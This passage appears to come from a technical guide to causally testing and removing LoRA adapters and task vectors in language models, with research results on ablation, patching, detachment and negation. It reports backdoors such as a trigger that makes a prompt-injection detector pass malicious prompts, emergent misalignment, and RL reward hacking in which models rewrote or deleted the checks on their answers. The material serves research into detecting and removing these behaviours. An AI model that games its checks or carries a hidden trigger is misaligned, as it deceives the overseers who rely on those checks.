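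Detaching the adapter shows what it does as a whole, but not which part of its training was responsible. Finding that out requires a second adapter, trained the same way but without the suspect examples. The two training sets should also match in superficial features such as answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The good advice seemed to make the model immune to the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao's team matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

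### Scaling the delta

The next test multiplies ΔW by a number λ and reruns the prompts at several values of λ, for example from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. If the behaviour grows steadily with λ, it is unlikely to be the result of a loading error or a few lucky samples. The results for λ below 1 also show whether a weakened copy of the adapter is enough to produce the behaviour.

The tester has to run the adapter at the strength it was trained with. Haseeb and Tahir trained rank-32 adapters with α = 64 and the rsLoRA scaling rule, which multiplies BA by 64/√32, or about 11.3. Software that ignored the rsLoRA flag would multiply it by 2 instead. The adapter would then run at 18% of its trained strength, and the tester might conclude that it was harmless.

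Above λ = 1, the behaviour can seem to disappear because the model is breaking down. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a related effect with steering vectors, fixed vectors added to a model's activations while it runs. It found the most misalignment at moderate strengths, and warns against mistaking the degenerate text at higher strengths for a return to safety.

Under the usual scoring, gibberish lowers the misalignment rate. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, count an answer as misaligned only if an automated judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. A tester should report the share of coherent answers at every value of λ to avoid mistaking incoherence for better alignment.

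### Switching off parts of the adapter

An inspector can set ΔW to zero for one layer or matrix and leave the rest of the adapter in place. This tests whether a conspicuous update is needed for the behaviour.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested each part of an adapter that improves reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapter modifies seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 parts. They switched off one part at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The largest changes came from layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, and parts on MLP matrices had more effect than parts on attention matrices. This measure responds to any change in the output, so it ranks parts by their general influence rather than their effect on reasoning.

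They therefore also tested groups of parts on reasoning benchmarks. The adapted model still did better than the base model when they removed all its attention updates. Removing its MLP updates instead made it worse than the base model on one of three benchmarks, and it did poorly on the other two. The remaining attention updates were trained alongside the MLP updates, so removing one group can do more than subtract that group's contribution.

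If either of two layers can produce a behaviour alone, switching off just one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so testing each layer this way makes both look irrelevant. The inspector can check for this redundancy by also running the adapter with only one layer switched on at a time.

### Patching activations between runs

Activation patching changes what a component outputs, not its weights. Lelle used it on the backdoor that made a prompt-injection detector label malicious prompts as benign:

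1. Run an adapter trained without poisoned examples on 30 malicious prompts that contain the trigger, and store its activations.
2. Run the poisoned adapter on the same prompts.
3. In four neighbouring layers, replace the output of one type of matrix with the stored output.
4. Count how many prompts the poisoned adapter still labels benign, then repeat for each of the 25 possible windows of four layers.

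Without patching, the trigger worked on 22 of the 30 prompts, or 73%. For each type of matrix, the table compares the effect of patching with how much the poisoning had enlarged the update.

| Matrix | Growth in update size | Lowest trigger response | Average trigger response | Windows below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj (MLP) | 2.9% | 10% (layers 17–20) | 37% | 6 |
| down_proj (MLP) | 1.9% | 3% (layers 18–21) | 28% | 13 |
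| v_proj (attention) | 0.4% | 47% (layers 20–23) | 61% | 0 |

The lowest response was one prompt when down_proj was patched and three when gate_proj was patched. That difference is small, but down_proj also had the larger effect on average, even though poisoning had changed gate_proj more. Patching v_proj had a clearly smaller effect, but it still reduced the response to 14 prompts in one window, so Lelle's conclusion that v_proj plays no part in the backdoor is too strong.

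Patching down_proj has a larger effect than patching gate_proj partly because of its position. In each layer's MLP, down_proj comes last and processes the combined output of gate_proj and up_proj, so replacing its output also removes the effects of changes to those two matrices. Patching gate_proj leaves the poisoned up_proj and down_proj active. The experiment therefore can't establish that down_proj's own weight change matters more than gate_proj's. Setting ΔW to zero for one matrix at a time would test that directly.

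The experiment gives better evidence that the backdoor operates in the MLPs of the middle and later layers. But it covers only one pair of adapters, and Lelle plans to repeat it with other seeds.

Haseeb and Tahir used patching to look for a cause shared by several adapters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and found an activation direction in each model that distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones. For each fine-tuned model, they then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the base model. From 368 candidates, they kept the five heads that moved the base model furthest along that direction. Three of the five were the same for all three models.

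To test whether the five heads contributed to the misaligned answers, they replaced the heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with those from the base model for the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten sets of other heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Chosen heads replaced | Other heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
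| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before, so incoherent text doesn't explain the drop. The medical result is the weakest, and the 95% interval for its difference from the control is 2 to 20 percentage points.

The heads also partly worked in place of one another. Copying the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for fixed harmful answers. This fits Haseeb and Tahir's account of a 2025 study in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. But the three models in the patching study share a base model and a random seed, so adapters from unrelated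 sources may have less in common.

Patching a head also replaces differences that came from earlier layers. As Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge, the method finds components that the behaviour passes through, which may not be the ones whose weights changed.

### Controls with the same size but no learned structure

A large enough random change to the weights can also alter a model's behaviour, so one control is to shuffle the entries of ΔW. This preserves their values and the total size of the update but destroys their arrangement.

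*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to a published edit of two MLP matrices in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 22.1% on questions about directions relative to an observer, and from 19.2% to 33.7% on StepGame, a test of reasoning about relative positions. Two versions of the edit with shuffled entries scored 1% and 2% on the first test and about 20% on the second, almost the same as the unedited model, so the size of the change can't explain the improvement.

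Shuffling the entries of a LoRA adapter's update changes more than the learned content because it spreads a low-rank update over thousands of directions. If a rank-1 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a top singular value of 1, shuffling typically reduces that value to about 2/√4,096, or 0.03. Xie and Alanwar found that spreading out an update weakens its effect on the spectrum even when its total size stays the same. A stricter control would keep the singular values and replace the singular vectors with random perpendicular ones.

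Random controls can also expose an edit that achieves nothing. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, try to improve the edited model further:

| Version of the model | Observer questions (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Published edit only | 34 | 69 |
| With Astra's further edit | 31 | 65 |
| With a random edit of matched size | 26 | 67 |

The other two rows show that the published edit had already produced the whole gain over the original model, which answered 0 and 39 correctly. Astra's edit would look like a success if it were compared only with the original model.

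### What a rank-1 adapter can do

Rank-1 adapters are easier to test because each can add only one vector to a matrix's output. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x,

ΔWx = α(a·x)b

The adapter always adds a multiple of b to the output, and the dot product a·x determines the size and sign of that multiple. If α = 1, a = (0, 3) and b = (2, 0), the input (5, 0.1) adds (0.6, 0) to the output and the input (5, 1) adds (6, 0). An inspector can therefore see when the adapter is active by recording a·x, a single number, for each token. Setting a·x to zero switches the adapter off, and holding it constant tests whether the behaviour depends on the adapter responding to its input.

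Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, a broad change in a model's behaviour. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a rank-1 adapter on bad financial advice, then sampling 50 answers from the model to each of eight harmless questions. Their adapter had α = 256, so its low rank limited the number of directions it could use but not its strength.

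Turner's team had reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, at about the point where misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues could not reproduce this link. They found one such turn around step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds of training produced many turns whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A turn is therefore unreliable evidence of misalignment.

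A direction that people can interpret may not have a clear effect on its own. The adapter that Ward and colleagues trained has rank 1 in every matrix, so it computes one number per matrix for each token. Some of these 448 numbers peak on recognisable text, such as the word "Wait" in a chain of reasoning. The whole adapter improved the model's reasoning, raising accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. But when the researchers tried steering the model with individual directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and they call the results inconclusive.

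Some higher-rank adapters also behave almost as if they had rank 1. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on one MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options and then described itself as risk-taking, although no training example had called the options risky. For most tasks, the adapter added nearly parallel vectors at different tokens, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

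Wang and colleagues then averaged those vectors and added the result to the base model without the adapter. On a task about identifying a hidden function, this reproduced the behaviour, though less reliably than the adapter. Steering vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor one.

### Training a model to describe its own weight change

All of these tests measure a chosen behaviour, but an inspector may not know what to look for. Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, can suggest candidates. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only after a trigger containing a three-digit code. They trained one further adapter on 4,660 of these. When an inspector loads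 this further adapter together with a suspect one and asks what topic the model was trained on, the model should name the hidden topic.

On the remaining 100 adapters, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the extra adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code (4.66), and on adapters of higher rank. In a second experiment, it recovered the headline behind a set of invented news stories with a score of 4.22.

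The version trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on news adapters, and the version trained on news scored only 1.22 on hidden topics, so each works only for the kind of change it was trained on. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the trigger code, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour may be inherently harder than naming the behaviour.

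A description produced this way is a hypothesis to test. Every adapter in the topic training set had a hidden topic, so the method may name one even for an adapter that has none. A natural check is to count basketball references with the suspect adapter on and off, but both counts may be near zero if the prompts don't contain the trigger. Even then, the description helps in finding the trigger, because it specifies which output to look for.

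### What the base model contributes

If a behaviour disappears when the adapter is turned off or shuffled, and grows with λ, then the adapter is a cause of the behaviour in that model. But the adapter may only switch on an ability the base model already had. "The behaviour is in the adapter" could mean that the base model doesn't show the behaviour on the same prompts and settings, which the on/off test can establish. It could also mean that nothing would bring out the behaviour in the base model alone. Finding a prompt that does so would refute this second claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

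Even the condition in a backdoor can depend on the base model. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, yet the model chose risky options almost only after the trigger. Since the vector didn't change between prompts, the rest of the model must detect the trigger. Restoring the base model's attention queries, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws on, disabled the backdoor. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that the vector uses the base model's existing attention.

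The edit that Yang and colleagues studied seems mainly to remove an obstacle. On the observer questions, at least 126 of the base model's 128 answers ran to the length limit, compared with 3 after the edit. The edited model also scored 94% and 92% on two tests of comparing distances. The base model could solve those too when the researchers turned off its separate thinking mode and asked it to reason in its visible answer, so it already had at least this ability before the edit.

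A rank-1 adapter in the same study probably added more. After training on worked solutions, it scored 100% on the observer questions and 98.8% on StepGame. Neither describing the method in the prompt nor giving worked examples helped the edited model, though many of those answers failed because they lacked a readable final label. The adapter's skill was closely tied to its training data. Its accuracy was 42% on StepGame levels harder than those it had trained on, and fell to between 0% and 2% on the distance tests because the model applied the StepGame method.

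The small size of an adapter's change isn't good evidence that the base model already had the ability. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that steering vectors often improve mathematical reasoning as much as full fine-tuning does. The paper presents this as support for the view that the base model already had the skill, but its working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. A small change could also combine existing features in a way the base model never would.

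Changing the base model while keeping the fine-tuning the same gives more direct evidence of the base model's role. Askin and colleagues did this by pretraining small GPT-2 models on artificial tasks, each with one answer labelled aligned and another labelled misaligned. For one hard task, more misaligned examples in pretraining made the misalignment from later narrow fine-tuning spread further. Misalignment also spread more widely from tasks a model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly. The same fine-tuning data can therefore have narrow effects on one base model and broad effects on another, so a tester should repeat the causal tests for each base model.

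## Detaching an adapter

Once tests show that an adapter causes an unwanted behaviour, the simplest remedy is to stop loading it. This leaves the original base model unchanged, provided that the base weights stayed frozen during training, nobody merged the adapter into them, and nobody trained the model further with the adapter in place.

An inspector can confirm this by comparing a hash of the base weight files with the publisher's. The detached model and a freshly loaded base should also give identical token scores for the same prompts on the same hardware and software. The adapter's name in a log is weaker evidence of which weights were running, because a second adapter can be loaded under the first one's name, as in an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

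### When the conditions fail

| What happened | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer merged the adapter and discarded the original weights | There is no adapter to unload, and the weights differ from the published base | Download the exact base version again |
| Software merged and then unmerged the adapter in low precision | Scattered weights differ slightly from the base | Reload the base instead of unmerging |
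| Training also changed other parameters, such as biases or embeddings | The adapter file has extra entries, or matrices it doesn't cover differ from the base | Restore those parameters from the base too |
| Someone trained the model further with the adapter in place | Subtracting both W₀ and ΔW leaves more than rounding error | Repeat the later training from the clean base |
| Someone trained another model on this model's outputs | Training records, or the same behaviour in the other model | Retrain that model on outputs from a clean one |

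If no copy of the base survives, subtracting (α/r)·BA from the merged weights recovers it only approximately, because of rounding. Suppose a base weight is 0.0625 and the adapter adds 0.0002. The next bfloat16 value above 0.0625 is about 0.06299, so 0.0627 rounds back to 0.0625 and the merge changes nothing. Unmerging then subtracts 0.0002, which gives 0.0623. Values just below 0.0625 are half as far apart as those just above it, so 0.0623 rounds to about 0.06226. The recovered weight is about 0.00024 too low, an error larger than the adapter's intended change.

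Most weights return to their starting value, because the spacing between representable numbers is usually the same before and after the merge, so the second rounding cancels the first. The errors mainly affect weights near a power of two, where the spacing changes, and weights smaller than the adapter's change to them. The effect on behaviour is usually slight, but the result is no longer exactly the model the publisher tested.

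### Why subtraction doesn't undo later training

Suppose someone trains a merged model further, changing its weights by a total of E. The weights are now W₀ + ΔW + E, and subtracting the adapter leaves W₀ + E. This would match a base model given the same later training only if E didn't depend on the adapter.

It normally does. Each step of simple gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current weights. The first step from the merged model therefore differs from the first step from the base by

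−η[∇L(W₀ + ΔW) − ∇L(W₀)] ≈ −ηHΔW

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and ΔW is written as a vector. Subtracting the adapter doesn't remove this term, and later steps add further differences.

A model with a single weight shows what can go wrong. The base weight is 0, the adapter adds 1, and later training moves the weight all the way to a target.

| Target of later training | Change E | Weight after subtracting the adapter | Weight if training had started from the base |
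|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a target of 3, the adapter had already supplied part of the target, so removing it leaves the model below 3. With a target of 0, the later training corrected for the adapter, as safety training might, and the correction remains after the adapter is subtracted. With a target of 1, the adapter already met the target, so the later training changed nothing.

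The same problem arises if the adapter stays separate while someone trains the base weights or a second adapter alongside it. This case is easier to miss because the original adapter still detaches cleanly.

A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire its fine-tuned behaviour, but has no copy of the original adapter to subtract. This sometimes happens through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt that elicits the trait during training, and is removed afterwards, can reduce this transmission. The method only works during training, so it can't repair a model that has already learned the trait.

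### Planning for removal

The last row of the single-weight example suggests a way to use this dependence. If a temporary adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training on data that contains the behaviour does little to build it into the permanent weights. After training, the developer can discard the adapter.

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with adapters they called security vectors. They trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs until Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers. They then froze the adapter, kept it active while they fine-tuned the model's own weights on up to 1,000 other harmful examples, and switched it off afterwards.

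After ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples, an average of 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the worst of five harmfulness scores from GPT-3.5. With the security vector, the figure was 0%, even though the model trained for more passes over the data. The model could still learn other things, and it correctly reproduced all 100 profiles of invented people when the training data included them.

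The protection weakened when the learning rate for fine-tuning was five times the rate used to train the security vector, but training a new vector at the higher rate restored it. The model's score on school maths problems still fell from 22.2% to 20.5%, compared with 19.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned something else from the harmful data, or that the long training itself lowered the score.

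Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, extended the approach to nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits across five model families. They kept the base model frozen and trained a second adapter for the task while the unwanted-trait adapter was active, then loaded only the task adapter at deployment. The two adapters were trained on data from different sources, so a developer doesn't need a matching harmful version of every task dataset.

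In one test, researchers trained a model on French answers in which every word was encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. With an adapter for the cipher in place, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed in this test because no prompt could make the original model use the cipher.

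Across the nine tests, the basic method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the temporary adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals are too wide to determine the size of the advantage over older methods.

### When the bad examples aren't all labelled

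Both methods need examples of the unwanted behaviour before the main training starts. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover the behaviour during training, and an automated monitor may catch only some cases. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, address this with a method called GRAFT:

1. Add two adapters to every MLP in a frozen model, one to retain and one to discard (the "forget" adapter). These are small extra networks, not LoRA matrices.
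2. Run the model with both adapters active, and let the monitor flag suspicious outputs.
3. Use flagged outputs to update only the forget adapter, and all other outputs to update both.
4. Remove the forget adapter after training.

The target behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by deleting a rule from the check, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first method.

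When the researchers penalised flagged outputs, the model stopped using the first method but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of answers, but the rate fell to 1.6% once they removed the forget adapter, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. In a version where cheating was impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model.

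GRAFT was also tested on Qwen3-32B, using training records of other models doing coding tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. One drawback is that a model that won't cheat when told to is not following its instructions. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over the other methods, and each method had only one training run.

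Similar designs can confine knowledge during pretraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to make a model's knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp removable. In one, called GRAM, they trained the whole model at once with a separate module for each subject. In the other, they trained a base model without the four subjects, froze it, and added a LoRA adapter for each.

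With complete labels, both methods came close to separate models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The adapters combined less well, and performance generally fell when more than one was active.

The difference was larger when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects, so lower scores mean better removal. GRAM scored 0.60, while LoRA and data filtering both scored 0.85. The LoRA method treated unlabelled text as ordinary training data, so the base model was trained on unlabelled virology papers before the virology adapter existed. Detaching that adapter still restored the base model exactly, but the base model already contained some virology knowledge.

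### Does the behaviour stay in the removable part?

Ward and colleagues tested whether the method, and not just the extra parameters, caused the drop in cheating after removal. They trained the same two adapters without using the monitor's flags, then removed one. Qwen3-8B still cheated in about 22% of answers, and Qwen3-32B cheated about 80% of the time on the coding tasks with the cheating prompt. The drop therefore depended on controlling which examples update which adapter.

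Riché and colleagues ran a similar control by replacing the unwanted-trait adapter with a random one of equal size. The results were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some tests, but much less than the unwanted-trait adapter did.

The removable part should also produce the behaviour when it is present. On a separate set of programming problems, the GRAFT-trained Qwen3-8B cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters and 9.9% without the forget adapter, while the starting model cheated 11.5% of the time. Gradually increasing one of GRAM's modules from zero to full strength restored performance on its subject without affecting general performance.

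A behaviour could remain in the permanent weights but appear only after certain prompts. Inoculation prompting sometimes leaves such triggers, including prompts that only share some wording with the inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with their basic method in three tests, but found some with the variants that keep more of the wanted trait. An automated search also found none for the basic method, and they call this result weak evidence that none exist.

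Retraining is a harder test of removal, because knowledge that was only hidden should return quickly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology knowledge to a removable part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After removal, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. This matched the strictest data filtering, while a model that had "unlearned" biology after training needed only 13 million. In a separate experiment with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the target knowledge leaked into the permanent weights of larger models.

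It is less clear why the model also stores most of what it learns from unlabelled examples in the removable part. One explanation is that once this part has specialised, similar examples mainly strengthen what it already contains. Shilov and colleagues support this with measurements showing that unlabelled examples of the target knowledge mostly updated the removable weights. Ward's team didn't find such a clear separation in exploratory tests of GRAFT. A simpler explanation for the puzzle experiment may be that the model was already earning reward from the first kind of cheating, so it had less to gain from the others.

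### What detaching can't do

Detaching an adapter restores the base model's behaviour, which can include behaviour somebody wanted to remove. *LUNE* (2025), for example, makes a model unlearn facts by training a LoRA adapter on wrong or contradictory answers while the original model stays frozen. This makes the unlearning easy to reverse if it damages the model, but anyone who can unload the adapter can also bring back the forgotten facts.

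Detaching an adapter also removes every useful change it contains. If a medical adapter has a backdoor, detaching it removes the medical training along with the backdoor, so the developer has to train a clean replacement or try to separate the two within the delta.

Planning for removal reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. In GRAFT, ordinary examples update both adapters, so some of the useful skill can end up in the forget adapter, which the developer discards. When Ward and colleagues changed the format of the programming prompts, removing the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points in four of five versions. In a small sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every prompt and never practised sorting, so removing the forget adapter couldn't leave a model that had learned to sort.

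## Subtracting a task vector

Negation can reduce unwanted behaviour that the base model already shows, which detaching an adapter can't remove. A developer can train a copy of the model to show more of the behaviour, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model.

### The procedure

1. Gather examples of the unwanted behaviour, set some aside for testing, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on the rest.
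2. Check that the copy shows the behaviour more often than the base does. If it doesn't, τ is unlikely to point in a useful direction.
3. Compute τ = θ_ft − θ₀.
4. Choose a target set and several control sets. Decide in advance how far the behaviour has to fall and how much each control may lose.
5. Form θ₀ − λτ for a range of values, such as 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and run every version on the target and control sets.
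6. Pick λ, then measure the chosen model again on data that played no part in the choice.

For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues picked the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on the control task. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, recommend the smallest λ that reaches the wanted reduction. A developer should compute both values and use Park and Cho's if it is the smaller of the two. If it is the larger, negation with this τ can't reach the wanted reduction without losing too much accuracy on the control task.

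The first step produces a model that is worse than the original, so the developer has to store it securely or delete it. For some content, such as CSAM, training that model would be illegal for most developers.

Ilharco and colleagues always applied a task vector to the pretrained weights it came from. They advise caution with high learning rates because, in their tests of adding task vectors, high rates hurt the combined model more than the individual fine-tuned ones. τ also contains whatever else the examples taught, such as their topic and style, so some developers instead subtract the difference between two fine-tuned models.

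### Two errors with LoRA factors

A LoRA adapter trained on the unwanted behaviour can serve as the task vector. To subtract it, the developer only needs to multiply the adapter's scale by −λ, so that the adapted layer computes W₀x − λ(α/r)BAx. Editing the factor matrices B and A as if they were the update itself gives the wrong result.

Flipping the signs of both B and A is a mistake because it leaves BA unchanged, so the adapter still adds the behaviour at full strength. Multiplying both by −0.5 gives 0.25BA, which also adds the behaviour.

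The other error is to add two adapters by adding their factors. Suppose a model uses two adapters, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, with the scales already included in B₁ and B₂. Adding the factors gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are cross terms that neither training run produced. For example, let B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0), B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ and A₂ = (0, 1). The correct sum has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but adding the factors before multiplying gives a matrix of four 1s.

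Negating B₂ first, to subtract the second adapter, leaves the cross terms B₁A₂ − B₂A₁. These terms are also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both B₂ and A₂ reverses them without changing the second adapter. Two equivalent adapter files can therefore produce different merged models.

The safe method is to combine the full products. To keep the result as an adapter, the developer can place B₁ and −λB₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂. The product is exactly B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂, and its rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. The factors already include their scales, so α must equal the new rank r to make α/r equal 1.

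### Forgetting image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues first tested negation on CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on each of eight tasks, including recognising digits, traffic signs, car models and satellite images. They then subtracted each task vector from the base model and measured accuracy on that task. The control was ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

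They compared negation with a random vector that had the same size as τ in every layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the target task. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Version | Small model, target | Small model, ImageNet | Large model, target | Large model, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 75.5% |
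| Fine-tuned on the target | 90.2% | 48.2% | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 45.7% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Negated task vector | 24.0% | 60.9% | 19.0% | 72.9% |

Subtracting the task vector lowered the large model's target accuracy by 45.8 points, while the random vector lowered it by only 3.9. ImageNet accuracy was the same after either change. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Gradient ascent removed the target ability along with nearly all of the model's other abilities.

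Low accuracy doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, negation reduced the large model's accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7%, while random guessing would score about 10%. The negated model must still be able to tell digits apart to score so far below chance, but it gives them the wrong labels. A developer who wants to remove the ability, and not merely produce wrong answers, should choose a smaller λ that brings accuracy close to chance.

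Ilharco and colleagues also used negation to reduce the models' ability to read text in images. They trained the models to recognise words printed over unrelated backgrounds, then subtracted the resulting task vector. Reading accuracy fell sharply, especially in the larger models, while ImageNet accuracy changed little.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

For the GPT-2 experiment, Ilharco and colleagues used online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1. They sampled 1,000 outputs from each version of the model, starting each one with "I don't care if this is controversial". The control was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

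| Version | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Negation cut the number of toxic outputs from 48 to 8, too large a drop to be chance. Its advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which left 18, is less certain because both counts are small. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, negation reduced the number only from 37 to 25, which could be chance, and the random vector reduced it to 32.

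Gradient ascent shows why the control is necessary. The model produced no toxic outputs because it could no longer produce normal text.

### When the base already shows the behaviour strongly

Across the image tasks, negation removed more accuracy when fine-tuning had added more. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain gives a less clear direction of improvement, so the opposite direction is also less clear. They conclude that negation works worst when the base model already shows the behaviour strongly, because fine-tuning then has little to add. For example, fine-tuning improved celebrity identification only slightly, and negation caused less forgetting there than it did for reading text.

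This limitation is awkward because a behaviour that the base model shows strongly is often the one a developer most wants to remove. GPT-2 was a favourable case because its toxic outputs were rare at first and fine-tuning made them 12 times as common.

However, the gain from fine-tuning is a better warning sign than the base model's accuracy alone, and the developer can measure it before subtracting anything. The large CLIP model started with nearly the same accuracy on car models (77.8%) as on MNIST digits (76.4%). Fine-tuning added 15 points on cars and 23 on digits, while negation left accuracy at 32.0% on cars and 2.7% on digits.

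Negation was least effective on cars and on a set of scenes. Both resemble ImageNet photographs, so Ilharco and colleagues also checked whether protecting ImageNet accuracy had limited the edit. Removing the overlapping ImageNet categories from the control barely changed the results.

For strong behaviours, they suggest training a model by gradient ascent, computing its difference from the base model, and adding only a fraction of that difference to the base. In their image tests, this gave a better trade-off between target and control than negation did. The main tables therefore make negation look better than it is, because they compare negation at a carefully chosen strength with gradient ascent at full strength.

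### A newer test with two controls

Ordinary negation requires a task vector from the same base model. Park and Cho developed a method that transfers the edit between image–text models with different architectures:

1. Fine-tune a source model on the unwanted task.
2. Show the source model a set of unlabelled images from that task, and record how fine-tuning changed each image's similarity to each class name. These changes form a table that doesn't depend on the model's architecture.
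3. Solve for a matrix that would produce the same changes in the target model.
4. Subtract λ times the effect of that matrix from the target model's last layer.

This negates a change in outputs, so it differs from θ₀ − λτ. Park and Cho tested it on six model families and eight tasks, covering 240 combinations with different source and target models. They used ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 categories, as controls.

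At λ = 1, the edit lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the unwanted task, 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 points on ImageNet. At λ = 0.5, the drops were 23.0, 1.0 and 1.7 points, respectively.

They also compared methods when the source and target were the same model, which makes ordinary weight negation possible. All of these figures use λ = 1 and are averages over 32 combinations.

| Method | Removed from target | Lost on CIFAR-100 | Lost on ImageNet |
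|---|---|---|---|
| Weight negation, θ₀ − τ | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Edit to the last layer | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| LoRA adapter trained to produce the reversed changes | 31.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

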